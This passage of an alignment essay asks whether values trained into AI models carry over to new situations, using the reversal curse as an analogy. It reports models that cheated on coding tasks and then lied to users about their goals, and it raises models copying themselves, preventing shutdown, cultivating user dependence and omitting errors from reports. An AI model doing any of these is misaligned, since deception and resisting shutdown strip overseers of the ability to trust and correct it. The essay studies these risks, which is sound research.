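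A developer could close the gap by also putting the value in the prompt, for instance with a standing instruction to report any errors. This resembles Lampinen and colleagues' method of putting the training text in the prompt, and it may be the simplest remedy for a known type of case. It is less useful for unforeseen cases, since a prompt long enough to cover them all would consist mostly of general principles. Models may also hold the value less firmly, if they give up values in the prompt as easily as factual claims there.

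### Reasoning in writing

If the office agent writes "I left out March, which is an error on my part", the word "error" is now in its context. It can also check whether each of its principles applies, much as a model can find a celebrity's name by going through candidates. In the discussion of Berglund and colleagues' paper, one participant reported that GPT-4 usually identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son after a prompt suggested listing famous people and their mothers. Searching for the right value should be easier, because a company has dozens of main principles at most, while there are thousands of celebrities.

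A question about Pfeiffer's son indicates what the model should look for, but the manager asked only for a summary, so the model has to consider honesty unprompted. Developers could train it to check its conduct before every important action. That habit, rather than each separate value, would then have to carry over to new situations, which is an improvement because one general habit is easier to practise widely than many specific ones.

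Written reasoning also doesn't ensure that the model acts on the value it recalls. Evans describes models at Anthropic that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When a user asked about their goals, some wrote in their reasoning that their real goal was to get as much reward as possible, and that humans would not like this. They then used their knowledge of what a good assistant would say to deceive the user, claiming that their goal was to be a helpful and harmless assistant.

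### Training data shows important things from many sides

Gwern's point about facts also applies to values. Novels, advice columns, accident reports and apologies all describe people admitting mistakes. Some of these texts start with an honest person and many start with the mistake, so a pretrained model has probably learned the connection in both directions. Brief fine-tuning on one sentence poorly represents how the model learned about honesty.

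This reply is strong for ordinary situations such as the sales report, but weaker for situations that only AI systems face, such as a chance for a model to copy itself to another computer or prevent its own shutdown. Humans have no everyday experience of these to write about, and much of what they have written is fiction in which the AI behaves badly. OpenAI discusses this as a possible cause of "self-fulfilling misalignment". Seeing a situation from many sides can also teach a model the wrong response to it.

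Developers can add better examples, but they cannot safely give a model real opportunities to seize power and observe what it does. Carlsmith replies that the step from safe to dangerous situations need not be large. Suppose a company checks a random sample of a model's work and uses it for further training. A dangerous opportunity might arise only because a task was not in the sample. The model could not distinguish that task from the ones it trains on, so the new situation would contain no new cue. Carlsmith presents this as a limiting case, and it depends on people or other AI systems judging the sampled work accurately.

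### Retrieval and wrong principles

A model that cannot name Bob's wife has not learned a false rule about marriage. If values failed in the same way, the office agent would send its summary without considering honesty, and a reminder might be enough to make it add the missing month. People who worry about AI systems with bad aims usually have a different failure in mind, in which a model understands what its developers want but acts on another principle.

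*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the second kind of failure is the main problem. In its account, a model with exactly the intended values would often score lower than one with slightly different values, so training favours the latter. For example, raters may reward agreeableness more than sincerity, so that a model gets the best scores by seeming nice and making people depend on it. The post does not attribute the problem to confusion about what the developers meant.

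The post also explains why abilities might generalize better than values. A model might wrongly learn that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. When it uses such an answer to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, which gives the model a reason to find and fix the mistake. A model that has learned to value people's dependence on it gets no such signal. It may notice this desire, but whether it tries to change the desire depends on its other desires, and nothing outside the model pushes it towards the values its developers intended.

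If this is right, the hopeful argument's second premise is false, because training does not reliably teach the intended value. The reversal curse, by contrast, concerns what happens after a model has learned something correctly. More varied text and written reasoning could help a model recall a value it has, but they would not correct a value that training rewarded by mistake.

Failing to retrieve a value can still do harm. The board would get the wrong total whether the agent overlooked honesty or put looking competent first. When a model fails to apply a value, something else determines what it does, such as a tendency to please the manager or the usual form of a short summary, so the two kinds of failure may look the same from the outside.

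### How far the analogy goes

The one firm conclusion from the analogy is that we can't assume a value will transfer to a new situation just because the value's meaning covers that situation. Anyone who expects it to transfer therefore needs evidence about that particular kind of transfer.

A trained value might transfer well even if a fact stated in one order does not. In the reversal tests, the model had to produce an arbitrary name that nothing else in the question suggested. In the office example, there are only two options, to mention March or not, and many things the model has learned favour mentioning it, including what it knows about accounting, apologies and angry managers. A value can also influence a decision without the model recalling any sentence that states it.

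How much transfer is enough depends on the stakes. Carlsmith notes that image classifiers are useful even though specially altered pictures can fool them, and thinks that models which follow instructions about as reliably as today's could safely do much valuable work. But Carlsmith says the standard must be far higher for systems that could cause a catastrophe, and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the strange motivations of AIs smarter than humans.
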